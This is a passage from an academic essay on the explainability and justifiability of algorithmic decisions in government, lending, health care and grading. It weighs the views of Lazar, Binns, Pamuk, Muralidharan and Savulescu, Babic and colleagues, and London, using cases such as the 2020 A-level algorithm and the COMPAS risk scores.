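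Lazar argues that a government cannot meet both standards in secret. He defends a *publicity requirement*, according to which those who authorise power must be able to determine that its holders are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Part of the argument is practical, since we cannot remove officials for breaking rules if we cannot find out whether they broke them. But Lazar also holds that social equality depends partly on how people understand their relations to one another, so if you cannot tell whether others are treating you as an equal, they are not. Authorisation also resembles consent, which counts for little when people do not know what they are consenting to.

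Lazar illustrates the point about authority with a town that deputises 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. She cannot show that she is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has tried and failed to give her authority.

The example shows that people must be able to recognise authority, but a badge would be enough, even if nobody knew how the computer had picked her. The case for explaining how a system works therefore rests mainly on procedural legitimacy. To check for that legitimacy, citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what data its developers trained it on, whether a trivial change in the input would reverse a decision, and who made the choices that led to the result. A class action revealed the averaging rule behind the Australian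 debt notices, and people could then see that the government had no justification for applying it.

Because the explanation is for the community, decision-makers need not explain every decision. They must be able to explain any decision if asked, but explaining the system as a whole is often enough, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow. They can explain some things privately to the public's representatives. For example, an army should not publish how it uses AI against an adversary, but it should tell the representatives of the civilians it protects.

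Lazar accepts that we may prefer a medical treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. But in medicine we can test treatments in controlled trials, and we usually have grounds to trust our doctors, whose interests align with ours. People who face a welfare agency or a social media platform often have none of these assurances.

### Reasons that people with different outlooks can accept

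Even when an institution explains itself, people may disagree about whether the explanation is good enough. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a bank that has to justify an automated refusal to a customer and may face a sanction if its justification is inadequate. The bank could cite the past successes of machine learning, the scientific rigour of its psychometric test or even divine providence, and the customer might be sceptical of any of these. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's own standards settle the matter, but if the customer's standards do, she can reject even the most accurate and responsible system.

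Binns looks for a solution in *public reason*, an idea with roots in Rousseau and Kant that John Rawls and others revived. It holds that those who impose rules on everyone must be able to justify them by principles that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. In an example from the philosopher David Estlund, even if the Pope knew God's will directly, coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine would be impermissible. Citizens do not have to agree with each decision, but they must be able to accept the kind of reason it is based on.

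Suppose a rental agency trains a system on the decisions of landlords who turned away tenants because of their religion. The agency cannot justify copying those decisions, because the landlords could not have justified them to everyone. By the same principle, a tenant whose religion used to get him preferential treatment has no grounds to object if the agency removes the bias. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) extends this principle to critics of algorithms. Calling an algorithm biased often amounts to demanding that others correct it, and that demand also needs a public justification.

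Public reason gives less guidance when people share a principle but disagree about how to apply it. Binns mentions online lenders who consider whether applicants capitalise correctly, because this correlates with creditworthiness. Nearly everyone accepts that lenders may consider the chance of repayment and should not penalise applicants for irrelevant traits, but people can still disagree about whether a correlation alone makes capitalisation relevant. Binns suggests asking whether a causal link is widely accepted, but does not specify the shared principles further.

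Jocelyn Maclure argues from public reason that organisations should be legally required to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, counts this among the "strong" requirements, which allow only sufficiently explainable systems. He replies that public reason calls at most for reasons why a system is permitted. The two may disagree less than they seem to, since Maclure thinks that institutions can often meet the demand more reliably than new techniques can. Binns also holds that a system's goal can matter more than its workings. For example, it may be more important to know whether a search engine favours popular, authentic or novel results than how it finds them.

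### Explanations that shift power

Pamuk (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, objects to two popular remedies, counterfactual explanations and technical transparency, because an explanation can itself change who has power over whom.

Suppose an immigration office refuses a man a residence permit and tells him that he would have got it with more money in the bank. Pamuk accepts that being able to act on the refusal is a gain. But he has learned neither the reasons for the decision nor whether the procedure is reliable, so he has to take the advice on authority. If he badly needs the permit, he has little choice but to follow it. Usually several changes would each have reversed the decision, and the office will mention only one or a few, so whoever designs the selection influences how he rearranges his life. Designers who choose what they think best for him are being paternalistic, and those who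 choose the technically smallest change are ignoring his interests.

Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency giving such advice to parents who might lose their child. It could tell them to stop drinking, get mental health treatment or move house, and they would probably try to comply even if they could not see how this made the child safer. Caseworkers impose conditions too, but Pamuk answers that parents can argue with a caseworker, and that the caseworker's conditions are more likely to make sense to them. When people follow an algorithm's advice, they also make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

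All this is a reason to give people more than counterfactuals, but it is not a good reason to withhold them. Parents who receive no advice are just as much in the agency's power, and they have less chance of keeping their child.

A government that opts for transparency would publish the model's structure and inputs and use methods such as LIME and SHAP to show which features mattered. Pamuk objects that this gives laypeople too much information, because it is technical, and also too little, because they need to know the methods' limitations to interpret the results. Someone has to interpret it for them. Officials often do not understand the systems they use, so they hire outside experts, often from the companies that built those systems. These experts decide what to clarify and what to leave out, they have their own interests, and the public has no established way to hold them accountable.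 Officials remain responsible even when they rely on experts. Cofone (2026) argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that AI does not relieve courts and agencies of the duty to defend their reasoning.

### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk distinguishes five things a government could justify: the decision in an individual case, the algorithm, the choice of what the system should optimise, how (and how well) developers trained it to do so, and its effects on society. Counterfactuals and transparency address the first two. She would concentrate on the other three, in what she calls a *system-level justification*. Officials would have to say what they set the system up to achieve, which trade-offs they made and who gains or loses. They can do this even if nobody can make intuitive sense of how a particular input led to the output.

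Pamuk borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron to explain which standards the public should use to judge such a justification. Under *forensic* accountability, we assess conduct by existing norms, such as discrimination law. Under *agent-centred* accountability, someone who acts on behalf of others answers to them, and they determine the criteria. Pamuk thinks the forensic approach suits an agency that only applies existing law to individual cases. But a machine-learning system creates new winners and losers, as a new budget does, so citizens should judge it as they judge a policy, through legislatures, public hearings, the press and protest. Officials may appeal to partisan values, and not everyone has to accept their justification. Pamuk therefore rejects Binns's approach, which places the standard beyond political dispute and so leaves citizens as passive recipients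 of justifications.

Her best example is the British A-level results of 2020. The government had cancelled these school-leaving exams, which largely determine university places, because of the pandemic. The exam regulator developed an algorithm that predicted grades from each school's past results and a ranking of its pupils, based on their teachers' predictions and earlier exam results. If nobody at a school had got the top grade in chemistry for years, the algorithm would tend to give its best chemist in 2020 the grade that the best pupils there usually got, however good she was. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the largest reductions.

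The chemist would have learned from a counterfactual explanation that she needed better school marks or a higher rank. Even if students had had time to act on such an explanation, it would have placed a further burden on those whom the algorithm treated worst. A list of variables and weights would have shown that school size made a difference, but not whether this reflected a real pattern or a design flaw. According to Pamuk, the government's account of its aims proved most effective. The government had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years, and these aims had shaped the targets and constraints that penalised some types of school. The public could now trace the unfairness to particular choices and to the people who made them. Protests followed, and the head of the regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

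The circumstances were unusually favourable, however. As Pamuk notes, the system did not use machine learning, which made it easier to connect its design with the results. Students also received their grades at about the same time and could compare them with what they had expected. People whom a welfare agency turns down one at a time over several years, by contrast, may never discover that they share a grievance. It is also hard to say how much of the anger in the grading case was due to the government's reasons and how much to the grades themselves.

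Pamuk also uses the case against Lazar, whose approach she classes as forensic. The education secretary had authorised the algorithm, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by race, sex or any other legally protected category, yet the public rightly condemned it. This objection is not decisive, because Lazar requires power to serve justified goals as well as follow proper procedures. It is also doubtful that the algorithm treated like cases alike, since two equally able chemistry pupils could get different grades because of how earlier pupils at their schools had done. But no statute settled whether a school's record was a relevant difference between them, and Pamuk is right that this was a political question.

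### The person whose case it is

The chemist could not learn from the government's account of its aims whether her teachers had ranked her correctly. Another of Pamuk's cases shows how much this can matter. In March 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a policy called "Catch and Revoke". An AI tool reviews foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and the government revokes the visas of those the tool identifies. According to news reports, the government revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It did not show the students any evidence or explain how it was using the tool.

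If officials told a student that she would have kept her visa if she had not used a certain phrase, other students would start censoring themselves. If they published the phrases that the system weighted most heavily, the list might include verses from the Quran, and the public would not know whether the system linked these to terrorism automatically or only in certain contexts. Pamuk would instead ask how the developers defined "pro-Hamas", whose posts they used as training data, whether the policy affects some nationalities more than others, and how the government weighs wrongly revoking a visa against missing a sympathiser.

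The answers would help Americans judge the policy, but a student who has lost her visa by mistake needs to know which post the government objected to and whether it was hers. She is also not a citizen, so if officials owe explanations mainly to the people who authorise them, she seems to depend on American voters taking an interest in her case. Lazar's account supports her claim better than Pamuk's does, because it extends duties of explanation to anyone whose freedom a system restricts, and due process includes a chance to see the evidence and mount a defence. But this part of Lazar's argument concerns what she needs to defend herself, so it is close to Vredenburgh's.

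Pamuk intends political accountability to supplement the courts, and leaves violations of individual rights to them. The student may need the courts, since a majority could hear the government's full justification, including its partisan values, and approve of it. Binns's version of public reason would then serve her better. She could object that the policy rests on a contested definition of terrorism that reasonable people need not accept, and her objection would be just as strong if most voters disagreed with her.

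### Banks and platforms

Pamuk writes about governments, and it is not obvious that a private firm owes the public anything similar. Lazar distinguishes between power that others exercise in our name, on our behalf and by our leave. Public authorities act in our name. Some firms act on our behalf, because they do work that a public authority could have done. For example, governments have largely left copyright enforcement to online platforms, which avoid liability by promptly removing pirated material. The platforms predictably remove too much, and so in effect rewrite copyright law without authorisation. Lazar applies the standards of legitimacy and authority to such firms about as strongly as to the state. Firms with ordinary market power act merely by our leave. They must be able to show that they have our permission, but the procedural standards may not apply to them.

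A bank that turns down a loan applicant usually belongs in the last group, so Lazar's argument gives her little support. It would give her more if most banks bought their scores from one supplier, as many courts do, because that supplier would then have the kind of concentrated power that worries Lazar about COMPAS. Binns would require banks as well as governments to give publicly acceptable reasons, though the standard for banks might be lower.

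Lazar argues that users' consent to a platform's terms is not enough to make its power legitimate, because their data also reveal things about people who have not consented, and because consent counts for little without a reasonable alternative. Aytac, a political theorist at Utrecht University, proposes that boards of randomly selected citizens should govern the large platforms' algorithms, partly to avoid handing that power to governments. Board members would need explanations that non-experts can understand, or they would depend on intermediaries as much as Pamuk's officials do.

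### Audits and published figures

If citizens mainly need to judge whole systems, regular audits and published statistics might seem to be enough. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has nearly tried this. When someone reports a concern about a child, its Family Screening Tool calculates a risk score using records from courts, jails, homelessness services and other public agencies. Call screeners use the score, along with their own judgement, to decide whether to send an investigator. The county published much of its data, described its methods, and commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study.

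Researchers drew conflicting conclusions. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and the commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Others found racial disparities in the predictions, which the screeners had mitigated because they mistrusted the tool. Still others argued that it discriminated against the poor. Pamuk objects that the dispute stayed among experts. The county never publicly defended its normative choices and trade-offs to the families most affected. More figures would not have made up for this, because they cannot determine how large a disparity is acceptable or how many needless investigations are worth one child's safety.

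Still, critics would have had much less evidence to argue from without the county's openness. Officials could also defend their trade-offs without opening the model. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) propose a similar form of transparency, in which an institution would explain what goal its system serves, how it measures success and what evidence it has of achieving that goal. An auditor can also check some of what Lazar asks for without seeing inside the model, by changing one input at a time to test whether the system treats like cases alike and whether small changes reverse its decisions.

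It is harder to check from outside whether a system decides for the right reasons. Suppose an auditor finds that the Allegheny tool gives higher scores to families who have often used public services. Their children may be in more danger, or the agencies may simply hold more records about them. Reading the model's parameters would not show which explanation is right either. The county would need independent evidence about what happens to the children, and it would then have to justify using those records to decide whose home to investigate.

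## Justifying the decision instead of opening the model

Even if Allegheny County published every parameter of its screening tool, a family could still ask whether the county had good reason to investigate them. Several philosophers have concluded that whether an output is right matters more than how the system reached it, and that institutions should therefore aim for *justifiability*, the availability of normative reasons that show a decision to be correct. On this view, an institution that can give such reasons would not also have to explain its model.

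### From describing a model to defending it

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two problems that are often confused. A model is *inscrutable* if people cannot make sense of its rules even when they can inspect them. It is *nonintuitive* if they understand the rules but cannot tell why the relationships behind them should hold. For example, some online lenders check whether applicants capitalise correctly. Anyone can follow this rule, but most people have no idea why it should predict repayment. A lender can deal with inscrutability by describing its rules in a way people can understand, but to deal with nonintuitiveness it has to explain why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas found that neither the technical methods nor the laws they examined addressed this second problem.

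They identify three reasons for wanting explanations. An explanation can express respect for a person's dignity and autonomy, show her how to get a different result, and reveal the basis of the decision so that people can debate whether it is acceptable. Advice on getting a different result is useful but limited, because it takes the decision as given and leaves the affected person responsible for avoiding bad outcomes. Only the debate about acceptability concerns justification. According to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explainable AI aims to support that debate.

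People usually rely on intuition to judge whether a model's reasons are sound. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia had linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Anyone who read the model and knew a little about asthma could see that something was wrong. Asthma patients had done better in the records, but only because they monitored their breathing, came to hospital earlier and got faster, more focused treatment. But machine learning is most valuable when it finds genuine patterns that nobody would have thought of, and intuition cannot distinguish these from flukes. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under, so that others can judge whether they took due care. These records would help critics, though careful developers can still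 adopt an unfair goal.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He reasonably demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but a shrug is enough when she suddenly starts to dance. He thinks requiring AI to be explicable in general is as odd as requiring it of children. A bank need not explain why it locked a credit card when a system flags possible fraud, since the customer can confirm the purchase, but it has to give reasons for refusing someone a loan, however it reached the decision.

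Robbins wants to know the considerations that led to a decision, so that someone can judge whether they justify it. A good track record does not provide them. If the best heart surgeon in the world left a sponge in a patient, nobody would accept her reputation as an explanation. Or suppose a system labels a man dangerous because of his race, and he happens to be dangerous. The label is correct, but Robbins would still want the judge to know that race played a role, so that she could reject it. He therefore only partly anticipates the view that the model can stay closed.

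He also argues that people can check a system's considerations only if they already know which ones are acceptable, and if they know that, they could write the rules themselves and do without machine learning. Babic and colleagues answer that we may know which considerations matter without knowing how much each should count. A law school could agree to admit students only on their college grades and admission test scores, and still use a model to find the combination that best identifies the most talented. People can also recognise race or a star sign as a bad reason for refusing a loan without having a complete list of good ones.

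Robbins would give the explanation to the person using the system. An applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income usually cannot tell whether the bank's limit was reasonable. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, replies that explanations both let the loan officer make an informed decision and give the applicant grounds for trusting it. She may need more than the explanation to assess the refusal, but that does not mean she can do without the explanation.

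### Reasons for each decision, or a defence of the system

In March 2026, Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu went further than Robbins. They argued that every reason people have given for wanting transparency is really a reason for wanting justifiability, so a justifiable system has no need to be transparent. They imagine a system called Justifiable AI, in which a black-box model makes a recommendation and a second model, trained on the relevant subject matter and on moral philosophy, produces an argument for it. A human then reads the argument and accepts or rejects the recommendation. The argument need not describe how the first model reached its output. (They think that the reasoning language models state for their answers may be of the same kind.)

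The argument should set out the *correct-making features* of the decision, the facts that make it meet whatever standards apply. For a medical treatment, these include how well the predicted outcome fits the patient's priorities and whether the evidence supports the prediction. Someone understands why a decision is correct to the extent that her belief in its correctness rests on a grasp of these features, and she cannot get this understanding just by taking an expert's word. For example, a prisoner denied parole would want to know what still makes him dangerous, so it would not be enough to show that a psychiatrist is extremely good at predicting who will reoffend.

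A month later, Savulescu published a different account of justifiability with Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen. They call a system justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They imagine a queue of 100 people who need a kidney. Fifty are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, and fifty are black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. The system gives the first fifty places to the white patients and puts Tom, who is black, in place 57. Anyone defending this order would have to weigh need, the chances of a successful transplant and expected years of life, along with commitments such as the irrelevance of race, and it is hard to see how they could succeed. A lottery could in principle have produced the same queue, and one could defend the result on that ground, but Babic and colleagues think a lottery is usually the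 wrong way to allocate organs.

They would also test a principle against its results. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and ends up refusing black patients four times as often as white ones. If the white patients were sicker overall, the principle may still be defensible. If staff more often failed to recognise illness in black patients, the hospital can hardly keep defending its decisions by saying it treated the sickest. If it then switches to treating the poorest first, the overall numbers may balance, but it should tell people about the switch and justify it.

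Muralidharan and Savulescu would use a second model to justify decisions, while Babic and colleagues think that people should do it, at least for now. They argue that facts alone can't determine which ethical principle to adopt, and that a model trained on public preferences would at best learn what the majority believes, which may be wrong. Slavery, for example, was wrong however many people supported it. They think nobody needs a justification for each purchase by an automated trading system, but a patient competing for scarce medical care may have a right to one. For decisions in between, they suggest that an institution could provide one on request.

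This disagreement matters in practice because a second model could produce a letter about Tom's health in seconds, but his complaint concerns the whole queue. The defence that Babic and colleagues ask for would address that complaint. It resembles Pamuk's system-level justification, except that it has to stand up to moral argument rather than satisfy political opponents. It is also slower and more expensive than the letter, because people have to study the system's results, and it may not tell Tom whether somebody misread his file.

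### When a model relies on stand-ins

Muralidharan and Savulescu's main argument against transparency is that models rarely use the features that make an output correct, and instead use *proxies*, variables that correlate with those features. Opening the model therefore shows which proxies determined the output, but not whether the output is correct.

Their central example is a patient named Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, with some possibility of remission, but would also cause nausea, mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. Dave comes from a culture in which food is central, and he sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy eating with his community, so palliative care suits him better. Neither he nor his doctor, Susan, has fully realized this. Susan is inclined to recommend chemotherapy, but a decision-support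 system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group, which correlates with his preferences and his susceptibility to side effects.

If Susan and Dave learned only that Dave's ethnicity had played a part in the recommendation, they might reject it, and he would get the wrong treatment. If they knew only that the system was highly reliable, Susan could recheck her reasoning, find no mistake and still not know whether to trust the system or herself. A justification would help by drawing her attention to something she had typed into her notes and then overlooked.

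The claim that Susan would otherwise lack guidance is too strong. Suppose there are only two options, the system is right in 99% of cases, Susan is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. The system will be right and Susan wrong in 9.9% of cases (0.99 × 0.1), and the reverse will be true in 0.9% (0.01 × 0.9). When they disagree, the system is therefore eleven times as likely to be right as she is. Those who think that tested reliability is enough would tell her to defer to it. But these figures are for patients in general. In one version of the example, the system is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years, and a good record at that may be little help in deciding what is best for a man with Dave's priorities.

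The example also assumes that the second model is right about Dave. Its main evidence is his background, and many people who love food would give up a good deal of enjoyment for a few more years. A patient like that could receive the same recommendation with the same plausible argument. He is protected because he can check the claim that his life would hardly be worth living without the pleasure of eating. If he hears only that his ethnicity affected the output, he has nothing to confirm or deny. Susan could still use that information, because she would know that the system might be generalising about his group and that she should ask him.

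Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that a health care system used to help allocate resources to patients. It treated predicted medical spending as a proxy for medical need. The predictions were accurate and unbiased, but at any level of spending, black patients were much sicker than white ones, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Muralidharan and Savulescu point out that someone could know exactly how the algorithm calculated spending and still not know whether its allocations were right, because that also requires deciding what the resources are for. The allocations were wrong if resources should go to the patients in greatest need. But if they should go to those who would benefit most, and if patients who use less care also benefit less from it, spending might be a good guide to who should get them. That last condition is doubtful, since people may use less care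 because they have trouble getting it.

This part of the argument is sound, because describing a model cannot settle what it should aim at. But the case does not clearly favour Justifiable AI. If a hospital used a second model to justify giving a particular black patient no extra help, the justification could truthfully cite how few appointments and prescriptions he had needed so far. It would not reveal that the algorithm ranked people by cost. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the bias because they knew what the algorithm was predicting and could compare its predictions with how ill the patients were. An institution can disclose what the algorithm predicts and how its predictions compare with patients' illness without explaining the model's internal workings, but neither disclosure justifies an individual decision.

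### A good reason for every refusal

The danger of relying on individual justifications is clearest in an objection Muralidharan and Savulescu raise against their own proposal. Sam is black, has a credit score of 680 and wants to borrow from a bank that uses Justifiable AI. The bank refuses him on the grounds that his score is below 720 and his income falls within a certain bracket. But the first model is racist, and it typically rejects white applicants in similar circumstances only if their scores are as low as 660. Either threshold could be reasonable, the lower one for a bank willing to take more risk. The banker sees one file at a time, does not remember the earlier justifications, and agrees with every decision.

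Muralidharan and Savulescu accept that this is unjust but deny that opening the model is the remedy. Explaining one refusal would not show that black applicants face a stricter standard, because that requires comparing many decisions. They also do not think that using race proves a procedure unfair. Past injustice has affected people's incomes, wealth and investment habits, and a bank cannot measure all these effects separately. A model that predicts repayment as accurately as possible will therefore almost inevitably draw on race, or on stand-ins for it such as names and addresses. If the likelihood of repayment is a fair criterion, the procedure can be fair even though the results remain unjust. They would rely on regular audits to catch Sam's bank, checking whether its justifications for different decisions are consistent, along with openness about the training data and testing.

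They add that the banker's procedure has to be fair, but the algorithm's does not. In a variant of the case, a bank turns down an Indian man named Shyam, whose score is also 680, because it requires 700 from everyone. It later turns out that the algorithm required 710 from Indian applicants, but none of them had scored between 700 and 710. Muralidharan and Savulescu consider the decisions fair because the banker applied the same standard to everyone. If an Indian applicant with a score of 705 had applied, the banker could have noticed that the justification did not fit him and given him the loan.

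She could have noticed because she had a standard of her own. Sam's banker has none, and accepts 720 for one applicant and 660 for the next. This also weakens the claim that justifiable systems are easier to plan around. Muralidharan and Savulescu say that Sam need only keep a reasonably good credit score and a sufficiently well-paid job, which is easier than meeting both conditions and also not being black. But if the banker approves any reasonable standard, Sam cannot know whether a score of 690 would be enough.

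Sam would also have trouble challenging the refusal. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, hold that people who want to contest a decision need to know its rationale as well as how the system works. The bank has given Sam a rationale, and nothing is wrong with it on its own. By Muralidharan and Savulescu's own account, he can object only because the bank's justifications contradict one another, and he would have to see other people's letters to discover that.

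Babic and colleagues compare justification to legal appeals, and Sam's case shows where the comparison fails. An American appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether he was inclined to side with the police because he used to be a prosecutor, though she would consider evidence of a bribe. But we also expect a judge who gives a reason to apply it in the next case, and lawyers can hold him to it. A reason that a second model produces afterwards does not constrain the first model's later decisions, so somebody has to make the bank apply it consistently.

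So auditing many decisions is a good proposal, and the stated reasons can help. If the bank told Sam that he needed a score of 720 and then lent to a similar white applicant with 690, it would need to explain the difference. But auditors could find the same gap in a table of scores, incomes, races and outcomes without reading any justifications.

Opening the model could also help them. If it were simple enough to read, they might see the two thresholds immediately. Knowing that a model uses race helps an auditor decide where to look, even where that use does not prove unfairness. Babic and colleagues describe an open and otherwise excellent procedure for allocating organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that people can understand a system perfectly and still not trust it. That is true, but patients are right to distrust this procedure,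 and they know this because they can see the rule about the car.

### Reasons that could defend either decision

Justifiable AI produces an argument whether or not the recommendation is right, and people may accept bad arguments. Muralidharan and Savulescu acknowledge this risk but think justifications will improve decisions overall. Any argument for a wrong decision must contain a mistake in fact or reasoning, such as an invented credit score or a failure to mention contrary evidence, and an expert may spot it. People also find mistakes in other people's reasoning more easily than in their own, which is why we have peer review. Institutions can reduce the risk further by making the first model as reliable as possible, so that the second model seldom produces an argument for a wrong recommendation.

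In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) examined how easily a dishonest institution could find acceptable reasons. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS system had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They set aside 1,235 as cases to decide and treated the rest as public records that anyone could use to check a justification. A justification could cite up to three facts about the defendant's charge and criminal record, but not race, sex or age. It was acceptable if people who shared those facts had reoffended significantly more or less often than defendants in general.

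This leaves room for cherry-picking. An institution that tries enough combinations of facts will usually find one that supports its decision, partly by chance, and the defendant never hears about the rest. Zhou and Joachims used this method to defend four sets of decisions. The first came from COMPAS. The second was perfectly accurate, labelling as high-risk exactly those who reoffended within two years. The third ranked defendants by race, and the fourth was random.

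| Decisions | Share the institution could defend | Agreement, race left out | Agreement, race allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 92% | 67% | 69% |
| Perfectly accurate | 92% | 67% | 68% |
| Racist | 88% | 62% | 92% |
| Random | 83% | 50% | 50% |

The institution could defend the racist decisions almost as often as the perfect ones. In more than 68% of cases, acceptable justifications existed for both a high-risk and a low-risk label. This casts doubt on the claim that experts can detect arguments for wrong decisions. At most one of the two labels is right, but both justifications cite real figures. The institution leaves out the facts that would expose the wrong label, and a reader who sees only one justification would have to know those facts already to notice the problem.

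Zhou and Joachims also tried something like the audit that Muralidharan and Savulescu recommend. For each justification, they measured "agreement", the share of people it fitted who had received the decision it supported. Agreement was 62% for the racist decisions and only 67% for the perfectly accurate ones, since any short reason has exceptions. An auditor who saw only the 62% could not tell whether the institution was lying or simplifying. When the auditors wrote their own justifications and could include race, agreement rose to 92% for the racist decisions but hardly changed for the others. For this test, the auditors needed the case records and the decisions but none of the institution's reasons.

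Zhou and Joachims ran a simulation without human participants, and assumed without testing that people would be satisfied with a simple, relevant and verifiable reason. Their justifications are also poorer than the ones Muralidharan and Savulescu have in mind, which would have to address the evidence against the decision. An honest bank with a well-trained second model could probably do better. But people want accountability largely because some institutions are dishonest, and a dishonest institution could choose both models.

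### Goals, motives and due consideration

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò would justify decisions by design publicity. Once an institution has published its system's goal and test results, people have grounds for thinking a decision is correct, even without a fully persuasive argument for it. Muralidharan and Savulescu object that this would not help Susan when she disagrees with the system about Dave, and they have a point, because she needs to know what she has overlooked. But design publicity would have worked better for the health care algorithm. A published statement that the algorithm measured need by spending would have given critics something to investigate, which a separate argument about each patient might never have done. Design publicity would also provide much of the material for the ethical defence Babic and colleagues want, as long as the institution defended its goal as well as announcing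 it.

Baum and colleagues want a second model to report the first model's "motivating reasons", so that Herbert, the personnel manager, can check them against the normative ones. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that people often cannot tell which option the normative reasons favour, even when they have all the relevant facts. Susan had this problem, but Herbert's is that the system may have ranked April last because of her race and gender. A fluent argument about gaps in her experience would make this harder to discover, so he needs to know the system's actual grounds, if some method can report them faithfully. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, doubt that post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP can. They call such explanations "fool's gold" and would rather use interpretable models where these are suitable, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

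Knowing the actual grounds for a decision also matters for fixing the process that produced it. Buijsman points out that, outside AI, people typically use explanations to make sure they change the right things about a decision-making process. Once an audit has shown that Sam's bank is biased, someone has to find out whether the fault lies in the records of past loans, the choice of what to predict or something else, and justifications that don't describe the model won't help with that.

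People can also object to how someone reached a decision. The philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers owe due consideration to the people they decide about, and that using opaque systems can violate this duty. They think the duty covers both what decision-makers believe and how they act. The applicant whom a loan officer refused because of her birthplace could make this complaint. Her debts would justify the refusal, but the officer never properly considered her application.

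Muralidharan and Savulescu could answer that under Justifiable AI, a banker considers the applicant by reading the reasons before deciding. That is true if she weighs the reasons and would have granted the loan if the reasons for refusing it had been bad, but not if she signs whatever sounds plausible. The answer also doesn't cover fully automated decisions, which they leave out of their account. Babic and colleagues suggest that giving a patient a morally sensible account of why he was refused care can respect him, even if he can't act on it. That seems right when the people who refused him had those reasons in mind, but much less so when the hospital looked for them afterwards because he asked.

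## The case that tested reliability is enough

A hospital may have good evidence that its model's recommendations are usually right, even if it can't describe the model or argue for each recommendation. According to *reliabilism*, a theory of knowledge associated with Alvin Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is right often enough, even if the person who holds it doesn't know how the process works. For example, most people couldn't say how a digital thermometer turns heat into a number, but they are justified in believing the reading. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people implicitly take the same attitude to machine learning. Several philosophers think this attitude is right, even when the stakes are high.

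### Aspirin, lithium and radical surgery

The philosopher Alex John London defends this attitude with examples from the history of medicine. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses a passage in which London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although it remains uncertain why it works.

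London adds that explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this made recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, investigators gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because these participants were developing more cancer and dying at a higher rate than the control group. London concludes that where we know little about the underlying causes, careful testing is a better basis for trust than a plausible explanation.

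If an opaque model is more accurate than an interpretable one, insisting on explanations can harm patients. Suppose that 1,000 of the people a hospital screens have cancer, and that the opaque model would detect 950 of them and the interpretable one 900, with the same number of false alarms. By choosing the interpretable model, the hospital would miss 50 more cancers, and that choice would be hard to justify to those patients.

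The example assumes that the opaque model is more accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and the empirical studies cited by Buijsman (2026) found no clear inverse relation between them. London's argument therefore supports using an opaque model only where it has outperformed the best interpretable alternative.

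Buijsman objects in an earlier chapter that London is wrong to compare a drug with a decision. A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it, by citing the patient's symptoms and the evidence that it has helped similar people. This difference is real, but a doctor who follows a well-tested model can give the same kind of explanation, by saying that the model has reliably detected cancer in patients like this one. However, she can't say which features of this patient's scan pointed to cancer, while a doctor who had read the scan herself usually could.

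London does not think that a good record in one task justifies using a system for others. He argues that the pneumonia model that ranked asthma patients as low-risk was correct about who would die under standard care. It would have been wrong about who could safely do without that care, but nobody had validated it for that purpose. He would restrict each system to specified uses, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and compare it with current practice in trials that measure what happens to patients. This is sound advice, but being able to read a model can show people which tests they have failed to run. Caruana and his colleagues found the problem with asthma by reading a model, and a test that used only the hospital's past records would have confirmed the prediction.

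### More than a test score

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop the position into a theory they call computational reliabilism. They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. In their view, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if the staff cannot trace how it arrived at the dose.

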